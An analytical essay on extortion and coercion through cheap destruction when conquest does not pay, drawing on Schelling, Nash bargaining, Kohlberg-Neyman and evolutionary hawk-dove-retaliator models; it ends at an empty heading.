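# Coercion by cheap destruction where conquest does not pay

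## Taking something and destroying it

Coercion means changing what another party does by threatening a harm that it can avoid by complying. Conquest means taking and holding what another party controls in order to use it. A party far too weak to conquer may still be able to coerce, because destroying something is often easier than seizing it. In the 1960s everyone accepted that the Soviet Union could destroy the people and buildings in New York, Chicago or Hawaii but could not take those places from the United States. On a much smaller scale, Greeks and Turks on Cyprus were able to hurt each other for years but could not seize what they wanted by force.

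Both examples appear in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966), which most later work on threats between states builds on. Schelling was an economist writing about the Cold War, but the underlying question is general. If conquest always used more resources than it gained, agents that live by conquest would die out or change their ways, but it is much less clear what would happen to agents that live by threats.

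### Brute force and the power to hurt

Schelling distinguished brute force from the power to hurt. Brute force takes or keeps a thing, as when an army occupies a province or expels an invader from one. It works by overcoming the other side's strength, whatever the other side wants, so it works on floods and weeds as well as on soldiers. The power to hurt works only on someone with something to lose. Destruction means ruining what another party values without gaining the use of it, so the destroyer profits only if the victim chooses to give something up rather than suffer.

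Opposing armies at least partly cancel each other out, and they cannot both win, but opposing powers to hurt do not cancel. If two countries can each burn the other's cities, neither can physically shield its own that way, though each may make the other afraid to start. Brute force also succeeds when it is used, while a threat succeeds best when nobody has to carry it out. Schelling attributes Denmark's submission in the Second World War to violence, even though the country came through almost unharmed by European standards.

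Threats can make people do things that force alone cannot. A policeman can knock a man out and carry him to a cell, or use a painful hold to make him walk there. For anyone living off others, this gives extortion an advantage over conquest, because a conqueror has to run what it takes, while an extorter can leave the victim to run it and collect from them.

There has to be room for a bargain, though. Whatever the victim concedes to avoid the harm must be a smaller loss to it than the harm itself, and the threatener must want that concession more than it wants the victim to suffer. Two parties that only want to hurt each other will do so without negotiating.

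Isegoria's blog post *The power to hurt is a kind of bargaining power* (2026) reprints the original preface to Schelling's book, which begins by observing that destroying is easier than creating. A house that took several man-years to build will burn in an hour for the price of a box of matches. Twenty billion dollars of nuclear weapons can destroy more than twenty billion dollars of foreign investment can create. These comparisons are slightly beside the point, since they set the cost of destroying a thing against the cost of building it. An owner who fears arson cares about the cost of guarding the house, which may be high or low whatever the house cost to build. Still, the gap between the price of the matches and the value of the house gives the arsonist something to bargain with.

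### What a threat is for

Deterrence is a threat meant to stop someone from acting. Schelling coined "compellence" for a threat meant to make someone act or give something up, because English had no settled word for it. *The Art of Commitment*, the book's second chapter, explains why compellence is usually harder. A deterrer can lay a minefield and wait. The other side decides whether anything happens, and "do nothing" is an easy order to understand. A compeller has to start something, set a deadline, make clear how much is enough, and be able to stop when the victim complies. Often this means hurting the victim until it acts, which the compeller must be able to sustain for as long as that takes.

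Schelling illustrates a failed compellent threat with a scene from the film *A High Wind in Jamaica*. A pirate captain puts a knife to a captive's throat to make him say where the money is. The captive keeps quiet. The mate laughs, because the captive knows he could not tell them anything with his throat cut. The threat lacks credibility, the target's belief that the threatener will carry it out if refused.

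A threat can also fail for lack of assurance, the target's belief that the threatener will hold back if the target complies. Someone who says "move back a mile or I shoot" must also convince the target that he won't demand a second mile next week, and little besides a long record of keeping such promises can do that. A deterrer has less trouble, because each day that the other side stays put and nobody shoots confirms the promise. Schelling remarks that ordinary blackmailers have the same difficulty as nuclear ones.

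Biddle's *Coercion Theory*, an introduction written for military officers, cites the political scientist Alexander Downes, who reviewed five empirical studies and concluded that compellence succeeds only about 35 percent of the time. That is a poor success rate for a government that wanted a quick solution, but it might be a good one for a bandit, depending on how much he loses when he fails.

Extortion is compellence for gain, in which an agent demands a concession and backs the demand with a threat that the target would rather never have faced. A retaliator punishes attacks on itself and demands nothing. Extorters and retaliators can look alike because they may own the same weapons and cultivate the same reputation for carrying out threats, but an extorter lives partly on what other people produce.

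In 1960, the political scientist Glenn Snyder named two ways deterrence can work, denial and punishment. *An introduction to deterrence by denial* (Rushby, 2025) quotes his definition of denial as "having the capability to deny the other party any gains" from a move. Snyder was thinking of armies that could block an enemy from gaining territory. Deterrence by punishment relies on harm, whether or not anyone can stop the attack. *Beyond deterrence* (2023), by Samuel Zilincik and Tim Sweijs, describes it as a threat of harm far greater than anything the aggressor could expect to gain by conquest. One example was the American threat to destroy Soviet society in reply to a surprise attack. Schelling pointed out that a hundred million deaths would not have stopped the attack itself.

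Rushby reports that leading theorists think denial is more reliable than punishment. One reason, according to the strategist Lawrence Freedman, is that if deterrence fails, a defender relying on denial still has some control over events, while one relying on punishment has to keep coercing. Another is that a navy can show in exercises that it could block an attack, but it can't show that it would be willing to retaliate.

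But denial works only if the defense suits the attack. A garrison that can hold a town against infantry may be useless against a missile aimed at the town. A holder that can prevent seizure but not destruction can use denial to stop a conqueror, but not an extorter. It can then threaten punishment in return, adopt a refusal policy (a standing commitment to make no concessions to extortion) and accept the damage when it comes, or meet the extorter's demands.

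### Two costs, four combinations

Defense dominance means that holding something costs much less than taking it from a prepared holder. Writers on international relations have mostly tied the idea to territory. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann 1998) compares the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Van Evera (1998) asks how likely a determined aggressor would be to conquer and subjugate a state with comparable resources, or how large an advantage in resources it would need for a given chance of success. By "offense" Van Evera means taking territory and holding it, not just attacking.

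None of these measures covers how cheaply the attacker could destroy the place and leave. That requires a second ratio, the attacker's cost of destroying something against the holder's cost of protecting it. This ratio can differ greatly from the one for conquest, so there are four combinations of cheap or costly conquest and cheap or costly destruction. The combination in bold, where conquest is costly and destruction is cheap, makes the question about threats hard.

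| | Destruction is cheap | Destruction is costly |
|---|---|---|
| Conquest is cheap | Austria facing Germany in 1938 | Hunter-gatherers' land facing early farmers |
| Conquest is costly | **The United States and the Soviet Union in the 1960s** | Germany and France on the Western Front, 1914–1918 |

Austria had no way to stop the German army from occupying the country or from wrecking it, and Hitler could say so to its chancellor's face. On the Western Front, trenches and machine guns made ground ruinously expensive to take, and they protected the people behind them as well: neither army could do decisive harm to the other side's civilians until it had beaten the troops in front of it. (Blockade did hurt German civilians, though it did not settle the war by itself.)

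The example of something easy to conquer but hard to destroy is the least certain of the four. Anyone who can easily seize a thing can usually wreck it easily afterwards, so the example has to be something very sturdy. Land may be the best candidate. Farmers took it from hunter-gatherers by outnumbering them, and people with stone tools probably could not have ruined it permanently.

Even before nuclear weapons, states sometimes coerced people through destruction that was easy to inflict where conquest did not pay. A colonial force could burn villages without catching the villagers who had escaped into the bush, and British aircraft coerced Arabian tribes in a similar way in the 1920s and 1930s. Between roughly equal powers, however, a country generally had to defeat the enemy's army before it could hurt the enemy's population on a decisive scale. Germany's V-2 rocket could fly over the armies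 to London, but Schelling notes that the Germans had no payload worth carrying. Nuclear warheads were such a payload, and after 1945 a country could do enormous damage to an enemy it had no prospect of defeating.

This explains why people have classed nuclear weapons both as favoring the offense and as favoring the defense. The argument for offense is that nobody can reliably keep the warheads out. The argument for defense is that attack stops making sense when the attacker will lose its own cities in return, so two hostile states can both be safe from invasion without either needing to outbuild the other. Both arguments are right, because the first is about destruction and the second is about conquest. Shielding a city from warheads costs far more than delivering them, but a state that invades a nuclear-armed country to use its farms and factories could lose everything it has at home. By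 Van Evera's test, which is the chance of conquest, nuclear weapons favor the defense. Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio, taken literally, fits less neatly, since it counts the forces needed to take territory and leaves out cities that the attacker loses without losing a battle.

A nuclear power is hard to conquer largely because nuclear weapons make destruction easy for the defender as well as the attacker. This kind of defense dominance depends on the attacker believing the defender's threat, unlike the protection that an ocean or a mountain range provides.

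Schelling also allowed an exception. He wrote that it was virtually out of the question for the United States to conquer the Soviet Union and use its economic assets, "unless it were by threatening disaster and inducing compliance." If that exception is large, a threat of destruction could make a country hand over assets that no army could seize.

### If conquest stopped paying

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill includes lasting defense dominance among the developments, some of them likely to follow from advanced AI, whose effects could last for much of civilization's future. Conquest has been an important way for one regime to replace another. MacAskill argues that this could end if defense stays dominant until there is essentially nothing left to invent. The initial division of resources would then matter enormously, and if star systems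 are easy to hold, the first owners could keep them indefinitely. He grants that past periods of defense dominance were temporary, because people eventually found ways around defenses such as castles and trenches.

MacAskill's definition compares the resources needed for defending with those needed for "attacking or conquering", so it combines destroying something with taking it, which the table separates. The distinction matters because he expects the starting shares to shape the final ones, even after some trade and gifts of star systems. Givers choose who receives their gifts, and trade leaves both sides better off than before, but extortion moves resources toward whoever is best at extortion. If payments under threat are large and frequent, the starting shares would be a poor guide to the final ones, even without any conquest.

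Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, approaches defense dominance from the other direction, as something that might save people from competition. Guive Assadi's worry is an "evolutionary future", in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Three conditions could each, in principle, prevent it: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong defensive advantage. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three are missing, its probability has a floor:

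P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Someone who gives each of these a probability of one half must accept an overall probability of at least one in eight. Assadi argues only that getting this minimum near zero takes a lot of confidence about the future, and does not defend particular figures.

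On this account, a strong defensive advantage would help because it would let a group ignore its competitors and still have a say over what happens later. Assadi's historical example is the Andamanese, hunter-gatherers on islands in the Indian Ocean. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers from good land on the major continents, but for a long time they had no ships that could reach the most isolated islands. I think the example proves less than it seems to, because distance kept out anyone who wanted to destroy what the islanders had, as well as anyone who wanted to take it.

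A group that is safe from conquest but could lose everything on its land to a cheap attack cannot ignore its competitors. The defensive advantage in Assadi's argument therefore has to protect against destruction as well as conquest. If it protects only against conquest, the last probability in the product is higher, and so is the floor.

Competition can produce such results without anyone wanting them, as the spread of farming shows. Farming produced more food from a given area than foraging did, so farming societies had more people and tended to win when they fought foragers over land. Hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Farming spread even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers.

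Selection can act in the same way on a disposition, a lasting tendency to behave in a certain way. A disposition's fitness is how fast it grows or shrinks as a share of the population. It can grow because its bearers have more offspring, attract more imitators or accumulate more resources. Small differences in growth rates add up. In an invented example, threat-makers begin with a tenth of all resources, and their holdings grow by 5 percent per period while everyone else's grow by 3 percent. The threat-makers own about 43 percent of everything after 100 periods and about 84 percent after 200. Assadi stresses that fitness and moral desirability are different properties.

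Conquest can directly fuel that kind of growth because the winner keeps the territory. Destroying territory uses up resources and gains the attacker none. An agent with a threat-making disposition, a lasting tendency to make demands backed by threats and to carry the threats out, therefore has to grow through concessions. These must make up for the resources it puts into weapons and into punishing everyone who refuses, as well as the damage from retaliation, and still leave it growing faster than its peaceful neighbors. When conquest takes more resources than it yields, aggressive agents lose one source of income, but threat-makers also gain some protection because their victims can no longer stop them by invading. It is therefore unclear whether threat-making stops being profitable when conquest does.

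## Bargaining theory: what a threat of destruction can extract

An extorter's gains depend on how large a concession a threat can extract. The mathematician John Nash found a way to calculate its size. His *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended his earlier work on how two people divide the gains from a deal to cases where they can also threaten each other. A version published in 1950 derives a solution both from axioms about the properties it should have and from a model of the negotiation.

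### Nash's rule

Nash modeled bargaining in two stages. In the first, each party declares what it will do if the talks fail. The payoffs they would get if both carried out their threats are called the disagreement point. In the second stage, the parties cooperate to maximize their combined payoff and split the gain over the disagreement point equally.

The arithmetic is simple when the payoffs are in money, or in anything else the parties can hand over. Let S be the largest joint total, and suppose the threats would leave player 1 with a and player 2 with b. Settling then gains them S − a − b. Player 1 gets a plus half of that gain:

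a + (S − a − b)/2 = (S + a − b)/2

Only the difference a − b depends on the threats. Player 1 therefore picks the threat that makes it as large as possible, and player 2 picks the one that makes it as small as possible. This is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Its value v is the largest difference that player 1 can guarantee whatever player 2 does. Player 1 ends up with (S + v)/2 and player 2 with (S − v)/2. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, credit this short form of the rule to Lloyd Shapley.

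Tobias Baumann's essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example that fits the rule well. Alice and Bob own $10,000 each. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money and cost her $500, and she threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000. She could get much more under Nash's rule. If she presses the button, she has $9,500 and Bob has nothing, so v is $9,500. S is the $20,000 they own together if she doesn't press it. Alice ends up with $14,750 and Bob with $5,250, so Bob pays her $4,750.

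Changing what the two can do changes the payment:

| What Alice and Bob can do | v | Bob pays |
|---|---|---|
| Only Alice has a button | $9,500 | $4,750 |
| Only Alice has a button, and Bob's defenses save half his money | $4,500 | $2,250 |
| Bob also has a weak button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and costs him $1,000 | $8,500 | $4,250 |
| Bob has the same button as Alice | $0 | $0 |
| Only Alice has a button, and pressing it costs her $10,000 | $0 | $0 |

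When only Alice has a button, Bob pays half the difference between the damage to him and what causing it would cost her. Defenses therefore save him money even if they are far from perfect. When both have the same button, each would press it if the talks failed, and they would be equally ruined. Neither can therefore charge the other for holding back, even though Schelling was right that two powers to hurt do not physically cancel each other.

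This depends on both sides having the same amount to lose. Suppose Alice owns only $1,000, Bob still owns $10,000, and each can spend $500 to press a button that ruins the other. If both press, they end up equally poor, so v is again zero and Nash's rule divides their $11,000 evenly, which means Bob has to pay Alice $4,500. Giving everyone the same weapons would therefore not end extortion if some people owned much more than others.

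### One threat and many victims

Kohlberg and Neyman extended the rule to any number of players. For each group, they calculate the largest lead in total payoff that the group can guarantee over everyone outside it. A player's share is the average of these leads over all the groups that include the player, with each group size counting equally. They prove that no other formula satisfies five conditions they consider reasonable. One condition is that nobody receives anything when there is nothing to share overall and no group can get ahead of the rest.

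Kohlberg and Neyman's 2017 working paper, also called *Cooperative Strategic Games*, applies the formula to a large number of people who can't produce anything without an official's approval. The formula gives the official a quarter of the total output. If the producers need the approval of two officials, the pair gets about 42 percent, but if either official's approval is enough, the pair gets only about 8 percent. When many officials can each block all production, together they get nearly all the output. The same would apply to something that many agents can each wreck on their own, such as a shared orbit or network.

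Penalties quickly reduce what the official can extract. If refusing approval brings a penalty equal to a fraction c of the lost output, the official's share falls from a quarter to (1 − c)²/4. A penalty of half the lost output leaves the official with about 6 percent.

Baumann wondered whether Bob would be safer if he could split himself into ten people with $1,000 each, but was not confident of the answer. By Kohlberg and Neyman's formula, Bob would be safer only if Alice could not choose which of the ten to ruin. If her single button ruins all ten at once, she can extract only $2,500 from them in total, compared with $4,750 from one Bob, because she cannot side with some of the victims against the others without ruining her allies too. If she can ruin them one at a time, at $50 each, she can again extract $4,750.

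### Whether Alice would press

So far Alice's threat has been binding. But once Bob has refused, pressing the button costs her $500 and gains her nothing. If she cares only about money, and nobody she deals with later will hear what she did, she won't press it. Bob can work this out, so he refuses and Alice gets nothing from the threat.

Kohlberg and Neyman consider this problem in a game where player 1 can threaten to reduce both players' payoffs to zero. If player 2 dismisses the threat as empty, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 5, while Nash's rule gives them 3 each. Kohlberg and Neyman argue that player 2 cannot ignore such a threat when the two are trying to reach an agreement. That is plausible if player 1 has some way to make the threat credible, but the formula doesn't provide one. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson (2009) recalls that the game theorist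 Reinhard Selten noticed in 1964 that the general theory of cooperative games had assumed away the problem of commitment.

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) examines how people bind themselves when they bargain. Suppose a buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants it for $16,000. Saying that he will pay no more is useless, because the seller knows that he would. But if he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, going higher is against his interest, and he only has to show the seller the bet. But the seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel it.

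Alice could similarly hire an agent who earns a fee for pressing the button and does not bear the $500 cost, or stake her reputation on pressing it. Staking her reputation works best if she has many victims, because spending $500 to punish Bob makes her threats against the others more believable. She might also pretend to be vengeful enough to enjoy pressing it, though Schelling remarks that this is easiest for people who really are vengeful.

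In a crisis game in the political scientist Branislav Slantchev's *National Security Strategy* (2014), a player who keeps open a way to retreat loses 0.2 on average, while one who visibly destroys it first gains 1 because the opponent then backs down.

If a threatened act is too terrible to be believable, the threatener can threaten a risk of it instead. In another of Slantchev's examples, a defender who can only threaten certain war gives way once the chance that the challenger is determined to fight exceeds 80 percent. A defender who can threaten a risk of war of just over 80 percent can hold out until the chance that the challenger is determined to fight reaches about 83 percent. The size of this improvement depends on the payoffs.

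Breaking a threat into pieces may help an extorter more. If Alice could destroy Bob's money $1,000 at a time, at a cost of $50 each time, she could destroy the first $1,000 to prove that she meant it and still leave Bob with $9,000 to protect. Slantchev similarly argues that an enemy who has lost one city still has a reason to give in, to protect the others, but has none after losing everything. Schelling adds that landlords find it easier to remove tenants by shutting off the utilities than by threatening to evict them by force.

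### Threats that hurt the threatener more

Destruction can also harm the destroyer, and many people believe that a threat cannot work if it would hurt the threatener more than the target. Kohlberg and Neyman's working paper seems to support this belief. In one of its games, player 1 can inflict a loss of two on player 2 by taking a loss of three. Nash's rule gives player 1 nothing for this threat, which Kohlberg and Neyman call not credible because player 1 would lose more.

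Slantchev uses a simplified Cuban missile crisis to try to disprove the general claim. The United States blockades Cuba, and the Soviet Union decides whether to run the blockade. If it does, the United States can fight or back down. The Americans would lose 10 in a war and 15 by backing down, so they would fight. The Soviets would lose 5 in that war but only 2 by not running the blockade. Each side compares only its own losses under each choice, so the Soviets give way even though war would hurt the Americans twice as much.

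Slantchev is right about this, and so was Schelling, who observed that pedestrians stop trucks by walking in front of them. But in Slantchev's game the demand is fixed and the Soviets cannot make a counteroffer. Nash's rule applies when the terms are negotiable and both sides want to avoid the disagreement point. In that case, a threatener who would suffer more than the target has the greater need to settle, and cannot extract a concession for settling.

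If Alice could commit to a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, Nash's equal split would no longer apply. She could demand $9,999, and Bob would be better off paying it than losing $10,000, whatever pressing the button cost her. Bob might therefore pay nothing, $4,750 or nearly everything he has, depending on who can commit to what.

Unlike most extorters, Slantchev's Americans also prefer fighting to backing down, so their threat is believable without any special device. An extorter usually gains nothing by punishing a victim who refuses, unless the punishment impresses someone else.

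### What Bob gets for his money

After Bob pays $4,750, Alice still has the button and Bob still has $5,250. Nash's rule then gives a second payment of $2,375 and a third of about $1,190. If this continues, Bob will eventually have about $500 left, and destroying that would cost Alice as much as it cost him. So if Alice can't promise to stop, avoiding the harm will cost Bob close to $9,500. Paying all of it would save him only $500, and he would do better to refuse if there were even a modest chance that Alice was bluffing.

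Schelling thought that such promises were valuable and hard to make. Corporations benefit from their legal right to be sued, because without it nobody could safely lend them money. If a kidnapper would like to release a prisoner, and the prisoner would gladly promise to keep quiet, they may still find no way to make the promise binding. As a desperate remedy, Schelling suggests that the prisoner could commit a disgraceful act in front of the kidnapper, so that each could expose the other.

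Bob may have more reason to trust Alice if she wants to extort him again next year, because destroying him, or taking so much that he stops earning, would end her income. She might therefore settle for a moderate payment every year, but Bob would have to keep paying indefinitely.

Myerson shows how a continuing relationship can make threats and promises believable at the same time. Two players meet twice. At the first meeting, each could gain 20 by being aggressive toward a friendly partner. At the second, they get 50 each if both are friendly and 20 each if both are aggressive. If both expect friendliness at the second meeting only after a friendly first one, a player who is aggressive at the first gains 20 but then loses 30. The reward and the punishment are both believable because, in either case, neither player can do better at the second meeting by changing its behavior alone.

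The theory allows Alice and Bob to settle into a pattern in which Bob pays every year and Alice would press if he stopped, because otherwise he would conclude that he need never pay again. It also allows a pattern in which Bob never pays and Alice never presses. Myerson, following Schelling, thinks that custom and history often decide between such patterns by shaping what people expect of each other.

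### The case for refusing

Bob could also commit himself to never paying. If Alice knows this, she has nothing to gain from threatening him and $500 to lose. Baumann adds that giving in harms the victim beyond the sum demanded, because other people learn that threats against this victim work and make more of them. This is one way extortion differs from ordinary trade, which attracts further offers of trade, even though the payoffs in a single deal look alike. The payments may also help threat-makers multiply.

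Suppose Bob's wealth recovers between threats. He loses $4,750 on each demand if he always pays, and $10,000 each time somebody carries out a threat if he always refuses. Refusal is cheaper only if he suffers fewer than 475 attacks for every 1,000 demands he would have faced as a payer. A policy of refusal therefore has to prevent more than half of the threats, so people must know about it in advance.

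Schelling stressed that the target of a threat gains nothing by being stubborn, or out of town, when the news arrives from someone already committed to the threat. The target has to be stubborn before the other side commits. Being unable to comply can also help. A voter in a secret ballot cannot prove how he voted, so nobody can profitably threaten him into voting a certain way. Schelling also suggested that the law could immediately confine a kidnapped person's friends and relatives so that the kidnapper would have nobody to ask for a ransom, though he admitted that this was perhaps impractical.

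A victim can make its refusal more believable by ensuring that it would suffer for giving in. Baumann's example is publicly announcing that one will never pay, as the United States has done with ransoms for terrorists, so that any later payment would be embarrassing. But a victim that refuses bears all the harm of the attack, while everyone else shares the benefit of discouraging extorters. Each potential victim would therefore prefer that the others refuse.

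Cheap destruction makes all this harder. Suppose Alice has to commit before she knows whether Bob will pay. She gains $4,750 if he pays and loses $500 if he doesn't, so the threat is worth making on average if the chance of payment is above about one in ten. Even if Bob has a firm policy of refusing, Alice will still threaten him if she is only 85 percent sure of it.

Retaliation matters more than the table suggests. Bob's weak button reduced his payment by only $500. But if he is sure to use it once Alice attacks, her loss from a failed threat rises from $500 to $2,500, and she needs at least a 37 percent chance that he will pay for the threat to be worth making. Baumann's own rule of thumb, which compares what a threatener can gain with what it can lose, captures this better than Nash's rule, because in Nash's calculation nobody ever has to carry out a threat.

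### When both sides commit

If Alice has committed to press unless Bob pays, and Bob has committed not to pay, she presses. She loses $500 and he loses $10,000, so together they lose more than half of what they owned. Each had a good reason to commit, but neither would have done so if the other had visibly committed first.

Schelling described how two sides could bind themselves to incompatible demands in a society where the words "cross my heart" are absolutely binding. If they bargain face to face, whoever says the words first wins. But if they bargain by letter, each may sign a binding demand before the other's arrives, and then neither can back down. Being hard to reach becomes an advantage, because the other side's demand can't deter you from committing if you haven't received it. The risk of deadlock may also deter both sides from committing at all.

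After a clash of this kind, both sides would like to undo the commitments before anyone carries out the threat. They will disagree about how, because every way of doing so favors one side, and because a threatener who backs off too easily loses the reputation that made the threat work.

Slantchev interprets the start of the First World War partly as a race like this. Mobilization was hard to stop, and a country that stopped halfway was exposed to attack. Germany's plan also required its army to attack Belgium within about two days of mobilizing, which left almost no time to negotiate. Historians still dispute how far Germany's leaders wanted the war, so it is clearer from this case how such a race can work than how much of the war's outbreak it explains.

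Baumann doubts that better information would solve the problem, and sees no obvious solution even if two agents can read each other's source code and predict each other perfectly. Perhaps the victim is built to refuse, and the threatener foresees this and makes no threat. But it is equally plausible that the threatener is built to carry out its threats, and the victim foresees this and gives in.

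If only one of two parties can predict the other, the one that can't predict may have the advantage. An advanced AI system might be able to predict a human perfectly while the human had no idea what the system would do. The human could then commit to a course of action, and the system would foresee this and have to adapt. This argument works only if the human really can commit and the system has not already committed itself.

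### Threatening to pay someone else

An extorter without a weapon can still threaten harm if it can give another party a reason to do it. *Non-coercive extortion in game theory* (Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a threat of this kind, in which the extorter demands a fee from its target and threatens otherwise to pay the target's rival to do something that is bad for the target.

Suppose a shop earns $150 a day if its rival keeps prices high and $90 if the rival cuts them. Whatever the shop does, the rival earns $100 with high prices and $90 with low ones, so it keeps them high. An outsider now commits to giving the rival $15 for every day of low prices. The rival would then earn $105 by cutting prices, so it would cut them, and the shop would lose $60 a day. The shop should therefore be willing to pay the outsider up to $60 a day to call off the offer. If the shop pays, the outsider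 never spends the $15.

The conditions for success are fairly strict. Ramírez and colleagues consider games with only one stable outcome, and the promised payment must be large enough to replace it with another single stable outcome that is worse for the victim. If several outcomes were possible after a refusal, the victim could not tell what it was paying to avoid.

Ramírez and colleagues call the scheme non-coercive because the extorter offers a reward and does not threaten a punishment. But the victim can avoid harm only by paying, so this is still extortion by the usual definition. The extorter also has Alice's problem, because paying the rival $15 a day wastes money once the shop has refused. Ramírez and colleagues point to smart contracts, blockchain programs that pay automatically when certain conditions hold, as a way to bind the extorter in advance. Walls and guards would not help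 the shop, since the rival does the damage by changing its prices.

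## Evolutionary models: when making threats spreads

A threat that works on one victim may still be a losing strategy overall, because other victims will refuse. Whether a disposition to make threats spreads depends on how well it does on average. Biologists and game theorists have built many models of such averages, but mostly for animal fights or abstract games, and few combine a demand with a punishment that also harms the punisher. A model simple enough to work out by hand is a useful starting point.

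### How many targets have to pay

Suppose a threatener demands the same amount, x, from everyone it meets. A share y of its targets pay. It punishes each of the others, at a cost to itself of c. Its average income per demand is xy − c(1 − y), which is zero when

y = c/(x + c)

If the threatener demands $1,000 and each punishment costs it $500, a third of its targets must pay for it to break even. If each punishment costs only $50, fewer than one in twenty must pay. So when destruction is cheap enough, making threats could be profitable even though nearly everyone refuses. (The formula leaves out the price of the weapon.)

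A target that would lose D if punished should pay a demand of x only if the chance that the threatener carries out the threat is above x/D. Bob, who has $10,000 to lose, should pay a $1,000 demand only if that chance is above 10 percent. Protection reduces D and so lowers the most the threatener can demand. If defenses would save half of Bob's money, he would pay at most $500 to avoid a 10 percent chance of punishment, and the threatener would then need half of its targets to pay.

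Selection also acts on the targets. If threateners always punish refusal, a target that pays loses $1,000 per demand and one that refuses loses $10,000, so payers become more common and threats become more profitable. As in Bob's case, refusing is the better strategy only if it prevents enough threats. It has to prevent more than 90 percent of them when the demand is $1,000, compared with more than half when the demand is $5,000, so small demands make it harder for refusal to spread.

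### Bluffers

Making demands and never punishing anyone is cheaper still. Suppose one target in ten refuses everybody, out of stubbornness or by mistake, and the rest pay as long as at least one threatener in ten punishes refusals. A punisher then earns $850 per demand on average and a bluffer earns $900. If targets can't tell the two apart, bluffers multiply faster until fewer than one threatener in ten punishes, and the targets stop paying. Bluffers then earn nothing, while punishers lose $500 on every demand and die out.

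Visible reputations can prevent this. Suppose some of the willing payers know each threatener's record and pay only the punishers. If the uninformed ones still pay everyone, punishers do better than bluffers once about 6 percent of the willing payers are informed. When punishers are still rare, however, uninformed targets refuse everyone, and a punisher breaks even only if about 37 percent of the willing payers know its record. Extortion could therefore be hard to establish and hard to get rid of.

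*The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973), an early use of game theory to explain how animals fight, describes a similar problem. If animals retreat from reckless opponents, others gain by looking reckless, so pretended rage should spread. Once it has spread, animals gain by calling the bluff. An animal could avoid this by being mad in a way that others can't fake. Maynard Smith and Price give the possible example of musth, a periodic state in male elephants in which a dark fluid runs down the face and other elephants keep away.

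*Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict* models animals that watch each other's fights. An audience generally makes aggression more common, because an aggressive animal is more likely to win later encounters with those who watched. When the animals are not closely related, though, serious fights are rarer than this much aggression would suggest, because watchers avoid aggressive opponents. An extorter with an audience could similarly collect more while punishing less.

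### Retaliators

Retaliation makes failed threats more expensive, as Bob's weak button did for Alice. If every target who refused did the same $2,000 of damage, the threatener would need 71 percent of targets to pay a $1,000 demand to break even. An extorter depends on targets who pay for its income, whereas retaliators spend money only when somebody attacks and have no further expenses once the attackers are gone.

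A standard game of hawks, doves and retaliators makes the difference clearer. Two animals want a prize worth x. Hawks always fight. Doves share the prize with each other and give it up to hawks. Retaliators behave like doves unless the other animal attacks, and then they fight. Each fighter has an even chance of winning the prize or suffering an injury with harm c, which is greater than x. In a population of doves and retaliators, a hawk takes the whole prize from every dove but loses on average against retaliators. Hawks can spread only if the share of doves is above c/(x + c), the same fraction as before, with doves in place of payers. If c is twice x, more than two thirds of the population would have to be doves.

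Retaliators are better at preventing hawks from invading a population than at displacing hawks already in it. *Shifts in evolutionary balance of phenotypes under environmental changes* gives the payoffs for this game and notes that a mixture of hawks and doves is stable. In that mixture, a retaliator does worse than a dove because it risks injury by fighting back against hawks, while a dove retreats.

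Maynard Smith and Price's original game had five strategies, including one that comes close to extortion. They simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing. A win scored 60 points and a serious injury scored minus 100, with small adjustments for scratches and time saved. Each dangerous move had a 10 percent chance of seriously injuring the opponent. Their "mouse" was a dove that fled when attacked, and their "bully" attacked but backed down if the opponent kept fighting. Their "prober-retaliator" fought back like a retaliator, but also occasionally attacked unprovoked and kept attacking if the opponent did not hit back. The table gives the average payoff to a single animal of each type in three populations.

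| | Among mice | Among hawks | Among retaliators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 29.0 | 19.5 | 29.0 |
| Hawk | 80.0 | −19.5 | −18.1 |
| Bully | 80.0 | 4.9 | 11.9 |
| Retaliator | 29.0 | −22.3 | 29.0 |
| Prober-retaliator | 56.7 | −20.1 | 26.9 |

Retaliators and prober-retaliators both hit back when attacked, so comparing their scores shows the effect of unprovoked attacks. A prober gets 27.7 points more than a retaliator from each mouse it meets and 2.1 points less from each retaliator. By the break-even formula, probers do better than retaliators only when mice make up more than 2.1/(27.7 + 2.1) of the population, or about 7 percent, which is the threshold that Maynard Smith and Price report. When mice are rarer than that, selection still favors animals that punish attackers but works against those that start fights to see who will give way.

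Seven percent is a small share, and Maynard Smith and Price point out that real populations always contain young, old, sick and injured animals that behave like mice regardless of their genes. Extorters might likewise survive on a minority that cannot resist.

Retaliation also depends on the victim surviving the first blow. Maynard Smith and Price note that if a single dangerous move seriously injured the opponent 90 percent of the time, striking first would be an advantage and a population of hawks would be stable. Cheap weapons that destroyed a victim's means of hitting back would have a similar effect, even if conquest remained expensive.

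Schuster, Sigmund and colleagues (1981), in *Selfregulation of Behaviour in Animal Societies*, found that an all-retaliator population can break down. They used equations in which a type becomes more common when its payoff is above average. Where everyone is a retaliator, nobody attacks, so mice do just as well and can become more common by chance. If they become common enough, hawks, bullies or probers can return, and the population may go through a full cycle before retaliators take over again. When the prize is worth less than the time wasted in a long standoff, bullies never disappear, because they give up quickly. In the paper's numerical example of this case, bullies make up a third of the population.

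*How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) similarly models political norm-breaking that persists because others hold back from punishing it. It also points out that equations like these let a type recover from an arbitrarily small share, whereas in a finite population the type is gone when its last member switches and can return only through newcomers, a new generation or experimentation. If the world had only a few dozen powers, extorters might come back less reliably than the equations suggest.

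### Punishers who advertise

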